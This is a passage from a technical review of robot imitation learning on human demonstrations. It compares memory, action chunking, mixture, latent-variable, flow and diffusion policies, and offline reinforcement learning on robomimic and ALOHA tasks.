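| Tool Hang PH | 29.3 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 67.3 |
| Can MH | 86.0 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| Square MH | 52.7 | 78.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
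| Transport MH | 11.3 | 65.3 | 18.7 | 42.0 |

BC-RNN does better on every human dataset in the table except Tool Hang with low-dimensional observations. The largest gain is on Transport, the long two-armed task, where success on PH rises from 17.3 to 71.3 percent. On Square, the gain is about 5 points with one operator and 25 with six (52.7 to 78.0 percent). The gain may be larger with six operators because the last few steps show the current operator's speed and style, so a policy with memory can continue in the same way instead of blending the styles of all six.

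On Transport, BC-RNN's gain over plain BC depends heavily on the input. On the PH set, the gain is 54 points with low-dimensional input but only 17 with images, where plain BC succeeds 55.3 percent of the time. The demonstrations are the same, so much of the larger gain must come from how badly plain BC copes with the low-dimensional input, not from the operators' behavior alone.

Tool Hang is an exception with low-dimensional observations, where BC-RNN scores 10 points lower than BC. With images, BC-RNN scores 47 points higher, so the lower score doesn't show that memory is useless for the task. Mandlekar and colleagues did no tuning for Tool Hang, and settings chosen on other tasks may have suited one type of observation better than the other.

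BC-RNN's scores also depend on how it predicts actions, not just on memory. By default, it predicts a mixture of several likely actions instead of a single one, which helps when operators use distinct strategies. When Mandlekar and colleagues made it predict a single action, success on Transport MH with low-dimensional observations fell by 58 percent in relative terms. That would take it from 65.3 to about 27 percent, still above plain BC's 11.3.

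The hierarchical method, HBC, shows that having memory in one part of a system isn't enough. The part of HBC that produces actions is nearly identical to BC-RNN, yet HBC reaches only 14.0 percent on Transport MH. This may be because its high-level network chooses each goal from the current observation alone, without using history.

If memory helps because people are non-Markovian, it should help less on machine-generated data. The results on Can fit this prediction, with memory adding 4 points on MG and 14 on MH. But this is a single task, and the PH scores are too close to 100 percent to add much evidence. The agents behind MG probably acted on the current state alone, as policies trained with standard Soft Actor-Critic do. Memory might still help a little on MG, because past actions give clues about whether a good or bad checkpoint produced the episode.

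### Chunk size in ACT

Zhao and colleagues trained separate ACT policies with different chunk sizes. They turned off temporal ensembling, which averages overlapping chunks, to isolate the effect of chunk size. Average success rose from 1 percent when the policy predicted one action at a time to 44 percent with chunks of 100 actions, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400. They attribute the dip to slower reactions and the difficulty of predicting such long sequences. ALOHA records 50 steps per second, so a chunk of 100 lasts two seconds, long enough to cover a short hesitation.

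Chunking also helped two of the older methods, BC-ConvMLP and VINN, but ACT remained well ahead of both. Adding temporal ensembling back raised ACT's best result by only 3.3 points, so most of the improvement came from chunking.

Chunks must have helped a great deal on the scripted demonstrations too, so these results don't show that chunks work because they handle human pauses. Each average covers four settings, the scripted and human versions of the two simulated tasks, and the paper doesn't give them separately. If the average was 1 percent without chunks, success on the scripted data must have been close to zero. With chunks, the human data can't account for all of the 44 percent average, because the complete ACT method scored 50 and 20 percent on the human sets, which would contribute only 17.5 points.

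Zhao and colleagues offer a second explanation, for both human and scripted demonstrations: chunks limit how far a cloned policy drifts from its training data. In a 400-step episode, a policy that predicts one action at a time makes 400 decisions, while one that carries out chunks of 100 makes four, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Adding pauses of known length to the scripted demonstrations would help distinguish the two explanations. If chunks mainly help with pauses, they should make a bigger difference on the edited demonstrations than on the originals.

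BeT and RT-1, which use past observations but don't predict actions in chunks, almost never completed the cube transfer with human data. Unlike ACT, both divide the possible actions into bins, and BeT uses an image encoder that Zhao and colleagues trained separately and then froze. These differences may also explain the failures, so the result doesn't establish that memory can't replace chunks.

### The risk of copying past actions

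Zhao and colleagues prefer chunks partly because chunks let a policy handle a pause without being given a history. A policy with a history may learn to repeat its own last action, since each action in most recordings is very similar to the one before. During the ten-step pause, for example, a policy that always repeated the last action would be wrong only when the pause began and when it ended. It would have a low error on the recordings but be useless on a robot, because once it stopped, it would never start again.

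A policy can copy its past actions even when it isn't given them, because it can infer them from how the robot has moved. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the gripper's velocity or the arm's joint positions and velocities to the low-dimensional observations in Robomimic, BC-RNN's success fell by 49 to 88 percent in relative terms. They suggest that the policy overfitted to information it didn't need. Velocity is also a good clue to the last action, so copying could have contributed to the drop, but they didn't test for it.

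Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured copying on three robomimic tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one, using either the demonstrations or recordings of the trained policy, and compared the errors:

$$\text{predictability ratio}=\frac{\text{prediction error on demonstrations}}{\text{prediction error on the policy's actions}}$$

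A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable from its earlier actions than the demonstrator's were, which is a sign of copying. Policies trained by ordinary regression had ratios above 1, as the objection predicts. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, had the opposite problem. Their actions were about 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrator's, even though they received 16 steps of history. Random sampling may be part of the reason, since a policy that draws a new plan every few steps can switch between plans.

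Torne and colleagues responded by training the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, a method they call past-token prediction. The aim is to make the network keep information from its history that it would otherwise discard. When the policy reconstructed all 16 past actions, its predictability came close to the demonstrator's and its success rate rose. While the robot is running, the policy can also sample several plans and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. Sampling five plans instead of one raised success by about 5 percent on three difficult simulated tasks.

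They also built four physical tasks that need memory, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing an old mug with a new one. Policies without history succeeded 15 percent of the time on average, and often failed because they picked the wrong object or lost count. Policies with history but no past-token prediction did worse, with success near zero on three of the four tasks, and tended to miss grasps and put objects in the wrong place. Policies with both history and past-token prediction succeeded 70 percent of the time on average.

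A later paper, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), questions whether long histories are so fragile. It compares nearly 200 policies trained with different amounts of history, data and network designs. On robomimic's Lift task, a longer history did not hurt performance, even with half the usual amount of data. On Square, it lowered success when data was scarce, but the drop was no longer statistically significant with twice the usual amount. A transformer of the type that Torne and colleagues used often failed with long histories, while a different network design did much better.

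All of these policies predicted their past actions, and some still failed, so past-token prediction isn't enough on its own. In the 2025 method, Torne and colleagues had also trained the image encoder on short histories and then frozen it, mainly to save computing time. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing the encoder also improved success on most tasks in the new tests.

Agarwal and colleagues also separated memory failures from handling failures in two simulated tasks, where the robot had to move a block to the center and then return it to where it started. Policies with a long history sometimes failed to move the block properly, especially with little data, but when they did move it, they usually returned it to the right place. The researchers suspect that these policies overfit when data is limited. In the version with grasping, policies with a short history often couldn't finish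 the movement at all, even when returning the block to the wrong side counted as success. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a hidden state in the demonstrator that a few recent observations don't reveal.

The objection therefore holds for the regression policies that Torne and colleagues tested, but not for their diffusion policies, which failed in a different way. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously tested how much diffusion policies rely on non-causal correlations in their history. Neither study varied the type of demonstrator, so it is unknown whether long histories are riskier with human data. Long-history policies also need more data, and human demonstrations are expensive. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this need by varying the length of the history during training. When data was scarce, long-history policies trained this way succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often,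 depending on the task, as those trained only on long histories. They only matched the best short-history policies.

### When the operator and the policy see different things

More memory won't help if the operator relied on something that never appears in the policy's input. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied this by changing how a robot hand looked on the operator's screen. Eighteen novices used a simulated five-fingered hand to try to put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand's real shape. The other twelve saw only dots at its fingertips and joints, with either all the dots highlighted or only those on the thumb and index finger. Four experts also did the task, seeing the real shape.

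The dots let operators see what the hand would have hidden, and the highlighted dots grew brighter near the mug. Novices who saw the thumb and index finger highlighted succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 352 for those who saw all the dots highlighted and 320 for those who saw the real shape.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained two kinds of diffusion policy on each group's successful demonstrations, using 100 at a time to keep the groups equal in size. One policy received the robot's joint readings and a 3D point cloud of the scene, which always included the hand's real shape. The other received the positions of the dots on the hand and two points on the mug. The table gives the percentage of episodes completed within 400 steps. Some of these values are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

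| Operators and what they saw | Policy sees point cloud | Policy sees dots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real shape | 47.7 | 56.3 | +8.7 |
| Novices, all dots highlighted | 54.0 | 53.7 | −0.3 |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 46.3 | 57.3 | +11.0 |
| Experts, real shape | 62.0 | 70.0 | +8.0 |

The demonstrations from novices with the thumb and index finger highlighted were the weakest of the three novice sets for one policy and the strongest for the other. The ranking of demonstrators can therefore change with the type of input the policy observes.

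The results don't support a simple rule that operators and policies should see the same thing. Policies trained on demonstrations from novices who saw the real hand improved almost as much when their input was switched to dots, although these novices had never seen a dot. The switch brought no improvement with demonstrations from novices who saw all the dots highlighted. What operators and policies saw also didn't fully match, because the policy received the positions of the dots but not the change in brightness that showed operators the hand was close to the mug.

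The changes in rank at 400 steps reflect small differences, with only about a point separating the thumb-and-index set from the real-shape set under each policy. The difference is clearer at 200 steps, where switching to dots added 15 points for the thumb-and-index set and 1 point for the real-shape set. Each group had six novices, so some of the differences may come from the individuals rather than from what they saw. The two policies also process their inputs with different networks, so the switch changed more than the information available.

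Yamaguchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the policies on a physical robot. With point-cloud input, the policy trained on the thumb-and-index demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 6 for all dots highlighted and 5 for the real shape. The two sets with dots ranked in the opposite order in simulation, but ten trials are too few to tell these scores apart.

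## Several ways of doing the same task

A person steering a robot around an obstacle may pass it on the left in one demonstration and on the right in the next, with nothing in view to explain the choice. Such demonstrations contain multimodal actions, meaning two or more distinct actions (called modes) for the same observation. Remembering earlier observations may not help a policy choose between modes, because the recordings can look identical until the paths split.

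In the ALOHA tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations score lower than those trained on scripted ones, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to multimodal actions and randomness in the human data. If they are right, learners that can represent several modes should have a larger advantage on human data than on scripted data.

### Averaging left and right

Suppose that half the demonstrations pass the obstacle on the left (action −1) and half on the right (action +1). A policy that predicts a single action $c$ has an average squared error of

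$$\tfrac12(c+1)^2+\tfrac12(c-1)^2=c^2+1$$

Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). If a policy must predict a single steering value $c$, its mean squared error is smallest at $c=0$, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle, which nobody demonstrated. If 60 percent of the demonstrations go left, the best prediction is −0.2, which still causes a collision.

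Absolute error is less prone to averaging. With an even split, every prediction from −1 to +1 has the same error, so the loss neither favors the collision nor rules it out. With 60 percent going left, the best prediction is −1, the majority's choice. But Kang points out that absolute error can still fail when a policy predicts a chunk of actions, because it fits the median separately at each step. If three demonstrations each swerve once, at different times, as in (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median at every step is 0, so the predicted chunk contains no swerve.

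Both examples assume that the observations are identical. If people instead go left whenever the robot starts slightly left of center, their choice can be predicted from the observation. A policy that predicts one action can then learn −1 on one side of center and +1 on the other, with an abrupt switch in between. Much of the disagreement over human data is about how often people act differently given the same observation, and how often the policy only needs to learn a sharp switch.

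### Mixtures of Gaussians

One remedy is to predict a probability distribution with several peaks:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\,\mu_k(s),\,\sigma_k^2(s)\big)$$

The network outputs a weight $w_k$, a center $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$ for each of $K$ bell curves, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded actions. In the obstacle example, a single bell curve fits best when centered at 0, the action that causes a collision. Two curves can be centered at −1 and +1, each with a weight of one half. The robot picks a curve at random according to the weights, then draws an action from it.

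BC-RNN predicts a mixture distribution over actions by default. When Mandlekar and colleagues removed the mixture, performance on Transport MH fell by 58 percent in relative terms. Six pairs of operators recorded that dataset, so it probably contains several strategies. The drop is some of the best evidence that a policy for human data needs to represent more than one strategy.

However, the mixture output also changes how much each error counts. For a single bell curve, the training loss is

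$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma+\text{constant}$$

An error therefore counts 100 times as much where the predicted width is 0.1 as where it is 1. This weighting could help even if people used only one strategy. Zhao and colleagues note that people are more random where precision matters less, and say that a policy should focus on where precision matters. A network that adjusts its widths does something like this automatically. If a policy with one bell curve of adjustable width did as well as the mixture, the benefit wouldn't come from representing several strategies.

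The 58 percent drop also can't show whether mixtures help more with human demonstrations than with machine-generated ones, since Transport has no MG dataset.

### The latent variable in ACT

ACT's style variable is a latent variable $z$, a set of 32 numbers that the recording doesn't contain and the network has to infer. During training, an encoder takes the demonstrated chunk and the robot's joint positions and outputs a mean and a variance for each number. The algorithm draws $z$ from these distributions and passes it to a decoder, which also receives the camera images and joint positions and predicts the chunk. This design is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Its training loss is

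$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i-\hat a_i|+\beta\sum_{d=1}^{32}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_d\mid a,o)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The first term is the average error over the chunk's 1,400 elements (100 steps for each of 14 joints). The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes information in the latent. It is zero if the encoder outputs the standard normal distribution for every chunk, and it grows as the encoder's outputs differ more from that distribution.

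In principle, the encoder could use one value of $z$ for "left" and another for "right", so the decoder wouldn't have to average them. But the encoder takes the demonstrated chunk as input, and there is no such chunk when the robot acts on its own. ACT therefore discards the encoder after training and sets $z$ to zero. The finished policy always predicts the same chunk for the same observation, so it can't go left on one attempt and right on another. If the values for "left" and "right" are on opposite sides of zero, zero may not give a sensible path.

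The released training command also sets $\beta$ to 10, which penalizes information heavily. Telling two equally likely options apart takes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and so adds 6.9 to the loss. To offset this, the information would have to reduce the average error in that chunk by at least 6.9, but the average error in Kang's trained models was only about 0.09.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues derived a general limit of this kind in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026). In one of their simulated navigation tasks, a path can take either of two circular routes around obstacles. Without information from the latent, the prediction loss is 0.459. A latent that identifies the demonstrated route 90 percent of the time must carry at least 0.368 nats. Using it can lower the total loss only if $0.368\,\beta$ is below 0.459, so $\beta$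 must be below about 1.25.

In practice, the policies failed well before that limit. Success was 96.5 percent at $\beta=0.01$, 17.4 percent at 0.31 and zero at 0.62 and above. In a task with four routes, it was already zero at 0.04. Datres and colleagues conclude that ACT's default of 10 is likely to produce policies with a single mode. They didn't train ACT itself, and their thresholds don't transfer directly because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the prediction loss.

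Kang measured how much the latent $z$ helps ACT's decoder by comparing each trained model's decoder error when it received the encoder's $z$ with its error when it received zero. At the default penalty weight, the difference was negligible on both ALOHA tasks. In six models trained on the original camera images, replacing $z$ with zero or with the $z$ of another chunk changed the error by less than 1 percent. When the penalty was removed, $z$ cut the error on Cube Transfer by 84 percent, so the test could detect a useful latent.

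Even without the penalty, the latent didn't represent anything like a person's style. Kang tried to use it to predict the timing, speed, smoothness and path length of whole demonstrations, and the best model explained 0.2 percent of the variation. The latent did contain information about the motion within the chunk, and explained 61 percent of the variation in average speed there.

Human demonstrations may contain few hidden choices for the latent to represent, so Kang also built a dataset with a known hidden choice. A script handed the cube over at a high or low position, chosen by a coin flip that the decoder's inputs didn't reveal at first. With $\beta$ at 0.001 or more, the latent still barely reduced the error. At 0.00001, it reduced the error early in the episode by 76 to 83 percent, but the policies succeeded less often than policies without an encoder, possibly because the decoder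 had learned to rely on $z$, which is fixed at zero when the robot runs.

### The encoder ablation and its re-run

When Zhao and colleagues removed the encoder, average success on the two simulated tasks fell from 35.3 to 2 percent with human demonstrations but barely changed with scripted ones. This is the pattern to expect if the encoder handles variation that only people introduce. They concluded that the CVAE objective was essential for learning precise tasks from human data.

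Kang's re-run did not reproduce the drop. In the ten pairs trained on the original images for 10,000 steps, the encoder's average advantage was 3.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6. In three more pairs trained for 100,000 steps, the difference was +3.9 points (−3.7 to +11.5). Both intervals include zero and exclude the published difference of 33.3 points. Kang also found no consistent benefit with scripted demonstrations, which agrees with the original result.

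On Cube Transfer with human data, Kang trained policies with random noise in place of the encoder's output. They succeeded 74.0 percent of the time, within half a point of both the policies trained with the encoder and those trained without it. These runs used the compressed images described earlier. The encoder's output therefore doesn't seem to have helped the decoder during training in a way the error measurements missed, although three runs per setting are too few to rule out a small effect.

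The cause of the published 2 percent is still unknown. An average that low means that policies without an encoder failed almost completely on both tasks, but Kang's averaged 45 to 47 percent with ACT's usual rules for choosing checkpoints and executing actions. Kang varied the training length, those rules and the version of the physics simulator, and never got close to 2 percent. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how long they trained for this ablation or how many runs they used, and the released code has no option for removing the encoder. Kang says resolving the discrepancy would require the original experiment's records.

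The re-run does not rule out an encoder benefit of around 10 points, or some harm. It also covers only simulated tasks, so the encoder could matter more on a physical ALOHA robot. Kang cites a paper and two public notes that report a benefit on other tasks, but each note relied on a single training run. Zhao, the lead developer of ACT, wrote in 2023 that the CVAE "might not matter much", and several later systems omit the encoder or make it optional.

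The human ALOHA demonstrations may still have several modes, because the penalty at its default weight would leave almost no information in the latent even if they did, as the coin-flip dataset shows. But the encoder ablation was the main experimental support for the claim that ACT succeeds on human data by modeling its variety, and the re-run removes that support.

### Diffusion and flow policies

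Chi and colleagues popularized diffusion policies for robots with *Diffusion Policy* (2023), arguing partly that refining random noise into actions can represent several ways of doing the same task. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) using flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies but mathematically simpler.

To train a flow policy, the algorithm takes a recorded action $a$, draws random noise $z$ of the same size and picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1. (This $z$ is plain noise, unlike the latent in ACT.) It blends the two into $I_t=ta+(1-t)z$ and trains a network $b$ to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

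$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert b_t(I_t\mid o)-(a-z)\big\rVert^2$$

To choose an action, the robot starts from newly sampled noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until $t=1$. Pan and colleagues used nine steps.

The loss is still a squared error, but it no longer makes the policy output the average of left and right. At $t=0$, the blend is pure noise and contains no information about the recorded action, so the best prediction points to the average, 0. At $t=0.5$, a blend of 0.3 means a 77 percent chance that the recorded action was +1. At $t=0.8$, the same value makes +1 almost certain. In a perfectly trained policy, positive noise therefore ends at +1 and negative noise at −1. Only noise of exactly zero stays at 0 and leads to the collision.

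A real network can't separate nearby noise values this sharply. Datres and colleagues proved that to give substantial probability to many well-separated modes, a smooth mapping from noise to actions must either change very steeply between them or send some of the noise to invalid actions in between. In their navigation tasks with sixteen routes, a flow policy found almost all the routes but completed fewer than half of its attempts. The policies that in theory represent variety best can still fail many attempts by taking paths between the demonstrated ones.

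### Flow against regression on robomimic

Pan and colleagues compared flow with regression, which is behavioral cloning with squared error, using the same networks for both. They argue that earlier comparisons gave diffusion policies better networks than they gave regression policies. The table shows success rates in percent on robomimic's human datasets, averaged here over three network designs. The score for each design is itself an average over the last five checkpoints of three training runs.

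| Dataset | Flow, low-dimensional | Regression, low-dimensional | Flow, images | Regression, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can PH | 99.3 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 94.3 |
| Can MH | 95.0 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 81.7 |
| Square PH | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| Square MH | 75.7 | 65.3 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| Transport PH | 69.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 | 69.0 |
| Transport MH | 33.7 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Tool Hang PH | 66.3 | 46.3 | 44.7 | 25.7 |

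Flow does better in every row, sometimes by 20 points. If it wins because different people use different strategies, its lead should be larger on MH, with several operators, than on PH, with one operator or one pair. The lead does grow on Square with low-dimensional observations, from 5 points to about 10, and on Can with images, from about 3 to 13. But it hardly changes in the other four comparisons, including Transport, where flow leads by 19 points on PH and 20 on MH with low-dimensional observations. The number of operators therefore explains little of the largest gaps.

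The choice of network can also reverse the ranking. On Square MH with low-dimensional observations, regression with a U-Net (a type of convolutional network) averages 82 percent, while flow with the same network averages 78 percent. On Transport PH with images, the best regression policy averages 87 percent and the best flow policy averages 83 percent.

### The case against multimodality

Flow policies trained on these datasets don't seem to have learned separate modes. Pan and colleagues chose situations where more than one action would clearly work, such as pushing a T-shaped block from a position where left and right are equivalent. They sampled many actions from the policy in each situation, and the actions always formed a single cluster. They then used the average of 64 sampled actions in place of a single sample. Such an average would cause a collision in the obstacle example, but on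 Tool Hang it only lowered success from 80 to 76 percent, and starting from zero noise gave 78 percent. On the block-pushing and kitchen tasks, averaging lowered performance by 2 points.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a policy that can't represent several modes but performs as well as flow. The minimal iterative policy (MIP) makes a first guess at the action and then corrects it once. Its training loss is

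$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\pi(o,0,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert\pi(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\rVert^2\big]$$

The inputs to $\pi$ are the observation, a draft of the action and the time $t$. MIP uses no noise when the robot runs, so the same observation always gives the same action. In the obstacle example, its first guess would be 0 and the correction would leave that guess at 0. Yet over the same three networks with low-dimensional observations, MIP averaged 73.7 percent on Tool Hang, 68.3 on Transport PH and 40.3 on Transport MH. Flow was ahead by less than one percentage point on Transport PH and behind on the other two. MIP was less stable with images. One network reached 90 percent on Square PH at its best checkpoint but averaged 4 percent over the last five.

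MIP needs both the second step and the noise during training. On Tool Hang, a version with only one of the two succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for MIP. Pan and colleagues think that the noise prepares the second step to correct imperfect first guesses. They also found that when they pushed the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, the actions flow and MIP predicted were closer than regression's to what the demonstrator did in nearby situations, although their errors on held-out demonstrations were no lower. They don't know why.

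Regression policies can also behave in varied ways. Pan and colleagues found that regression produced about as wide a range of subtask orders as flow in the kitchen, where people did the subtasks in many different orders. Datres and colleagues independently found the same kind of variety in a task where a robot pushes two blocks in either order. Their regression policy produced orders with an entropy of 0.98 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even split.

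A deterministic policy can complete the task in different orders because the starting positions vary. Pan and colleagues point out that observations have many dimensions and datasets are small, so two demonstrations rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly identical observations. The policy learns to switch sharply between orders, and small differences in the starting positions determine which one it follows.

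Datres and colleagues estimated how often real conflicts occur. For a sample of moments in each dataset, they found similar states in other demonstrations and counted the distinct groups of actions, or modes, that followed. They checked the method on their navigation tasks, which had 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, and got estimates of 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. The human kitchen demonstrations averaged 1.14 modes over the next 10 actions and 1.23 over the next 30. Estimates for the block-pushing datasets were also close to 1.

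### The case for multimodality

When demonstrations do conflict, regression can fail completely. It never succeeded on the four navigation tasks, where the policy sees one image at the start and has to commit to a whole path. Datres and colleagues also ran a physical test in which a surgical robot had to grasp a piece of model bowel on either side of a sensitive area. They recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. The regression policy averaged the two and failed all 20 trials.

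A latent-variable policy that learned only one of the two sides succeeded in 85 percent of trials. A policy therefore doesn't need to reproduce every way of doing a task, as long as it consistently follows one. The experiment is weak evidence of how often people create such conflicts on their own, because the researchers deliberately balanced the two sides.

Less controlled recordings may contain more ways of doing the same task. *From Play to Policy* (2022) describes learning from "play" data, in which people use objects freely without a fixed task. A policy with a single mode was enough for some individual tasks, such as opening an oven door. With more interconnected play, a multimodal policy was always needed to avoid settling on poor solutions. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality matters when one policy learns many tasks.

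Some of Pan and colleagues' own results also suggest that human variation contributes to flow's advantage. They trained a flow policy on the human Tool Hang demonstrations, ran it without noise to record a deterministic dataset, and retrained both the flow and regression policies on it. Flow's success fell from 78 to 72 percent while regression's rose from 58 to 64, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 8. They emphasize that a gap remains even without any multimodality.

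The new dataset lacks multimodality, and the trained policy that produced it may also move more smoothly than a person and pause less. In a related experiment with smaller networks, Pan and colleagues added delays, or delays and noise, to a policy as it recorded demonstrations. Averaged over three networks, flow led regression by 29 points on the human data, 15 on the deterministic data, 8 with delays, and 11 with delays and noise. Neither change to the policy reproduced the advantage that flow had on human data.

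Pan and colleagues found that training with absolute error generally gave better results than training with squared error, which they attribute to learning the median action instead of the mean. With one network, absolute error raised regression's average success rate on Tool Hang from 37 to 65 percent. Flow trained with absolute error reached 84 percent with the same network, so averaging actions could explain some of regression's weakness but probably not all of it.

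### Multimodality and the ALOHA gap

ACT's latent carries almost no information, so ACT is in effect a regression policy that predicts chunks of actions and is trained with absolute error. It still completes about three quarters of its attempts on Cube Transfer after long training on human data, so a single-mode policy can learn the task despite any multimodality in those demonstrations. BeT can represent several modes, because its action bins can keep left and right apart, but it almost never completed the transfer with human data, possibly because it lacked action chunks.

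A more direct test would be to train flow and regression policies with the same network on both the scripted and the human ALOHA demonstrations. If multimodal actions cause the drop on human data, flow's performance should fall much less than regression's between the scripted and human demonstrations. Testing MIP as well would be useful, because a similar benefit from MIP would suggest that the benefit comes from its correction step and not from representing several modes. Kang and Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration without a flow or diffusion policy, while Pan and colleagues tested flow on other tasks. Datres and colleagues' estimate of the number of modes would also help, but they didn't apply it to the ALOHA demonstrations or to robomimic's PH and MH sets.

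## Uneven skill and the limits of offline reinforcement learning

Operators differ in skill as well as in method. Behavioral cloning copies their mistakes, whereas offline reinforcement learning can in principle use the reward to avoid them. On robomimic's human datasets, however, the offline method BCQ performed much worse than cloning, although it had beaten cloning on machine-generated data.

### Success by operator skill

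Mandlekar and colleagues split the MH datasets for Can and Square by operator skill into groups of 100 demonstrations, then trained on each group alone and on pairs of groups. The table gives success rates in percent with low-dimensional observations.

| Operators | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Can, BCQ | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN | Square, BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |
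| Okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| Better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Worse and okay | 74.7 | 98.7 | 50.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 8.7 |
| Worse and better | 76.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 |
| Okay and better | 90.7 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 22.0 |

When demonstrations from the "worse" pair of operators replace those from the "better" pair, plain behavioral cloning loses 27 points on Can and 37 on Square. BC-RNN, which has memory, loses only 7 points on Can but 27 on Square. A shortage of data can't explain these drops, because the "worse" operators were slower, so their datasets contain about twice as many time steps.

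Their slowness may also explain part of the drop by leaving less time to retry. Every policy in the table had 500 steps to finish. On Square, the "better" pair took 185 steps on average and the "worse" pair 357, so only a policy that copies the "better" pair has time for a second full attempt after a failure.

Adding the "worse" demonstrations to the "better" ones lowers plain cloning's success from 83.3 to 76.0 percent on Can and from 58.7 to 46.7 percent on Square. Adding the "worse" demonstrations to the "okay" ones raises it slightly on both tasks. BC-RNN improves in all four cases. On Square, 100 "worse" demonstrations raise its success almost as much as 100 "okay" ones (to 73.3 and 74.0 percent). It does better with 200 demonstrations from the single PH operator, at 84.0 percent.

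Whether BC-RNN benefits from weak demonstrations is less clear when it learns from camera images. With the "worse" set added to the "better" one, its success rate fell from 96.0 to 92.7 percent on Can and from 60.0 to 57.3 percent on Square. Both drops are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance, but there is no sign that doubling the demonstrations helped.

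On Transport, where two people each control one arm, the operators' skill labels predict success poorly. With 50 demonstrations from two "better" operators and low-dimensional observations, BC-RNN succeeded 18.7 percent of the time. With a "better" and a "worse" operator it succeeded 22.7 percent of the time, and with a "better" and an "okay" operator only 7.3 percent. The hierarchical method HBC produced the same ranking, although the "better" and "worse" pair was the slowest. Each combination has only one pair of people, so the results may reflect how well those two worked together.

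### Control interfaces and incompatible operators

An operator's apparent skill also depends on the equipment. In a 2026 study of SEW-Mimic, a method for teleoperating robots, policies trained on one operator's demonstrations were about three times as successful with one control interface as with another. All the robomimic operators used smartphones, so the skill groups partly reflect how well each person could use one to control the robot. The same six people might rank differently with ALOHA's leader arms.

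Two skilled operators can also produce a poor dataset together. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) give the example of one person who reaches down and then across to an object while another reaches across and then down. They measured how compatible each new demonstration was with a policy trained on earlier ones. Using this measure to filter out conflicting demonstrations, or to guide new operators toward compatible ones, improved the policies. Filtering by reward wouldn't have the same effect, because both routes succeed.

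### How offline reinforcement learning uses the reward

With discounting, Robomimic's all-or-nothing reward can distinguish fast operators from slow ones. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, success after 143 steps, the "better" average on Can, has a discounted value of $0.99^{143}\approx0.24$ at the start. Success after 304 steps, the "worse" average, has a value of about 0.05. An accurate Q-network would therefore assign higher values to the faster operators' actions.

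It could also remove pauses. In the earlier example of a person who waits ten steps above a cube, each step of waiting leads back to the same observation. Waiting one step is then worth 99 percent as much as moving at once, so the best policy moves immediately. But a Q-network with errors larger than that 1 percent difference could easily choose to wait.

BCQ trains its Q-network toward a target $y$ for each recorded step:

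$$y=r+\gamma\max_{i=1,\dots,N}Q'(s',a_i),\qquad a_i\sim p_\omega(\cdot\mid s')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next observation and $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-network. The generator $p_\omega$, trained to imitate the recorded actions, proposes the $N$ candidates. At the end of an episode, $y$ equals $r$. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$. When the robot runs, BCQ samples candidates again and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value. Mandlekar and colleagues used 10 candidates during training and 100 when running the robot.

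CQL lets its policy $\pi$ propose actions more freely, but adds a penalty to the Q-network's loss:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The penalty lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises those of recorded actions. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values, so it gains little from an action that the recordings don't support. (The formula printed in the robomimic paper has the two terms in the penalty the other way round, which would have the opposite effect.)

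### BCQ loses its lead on human data

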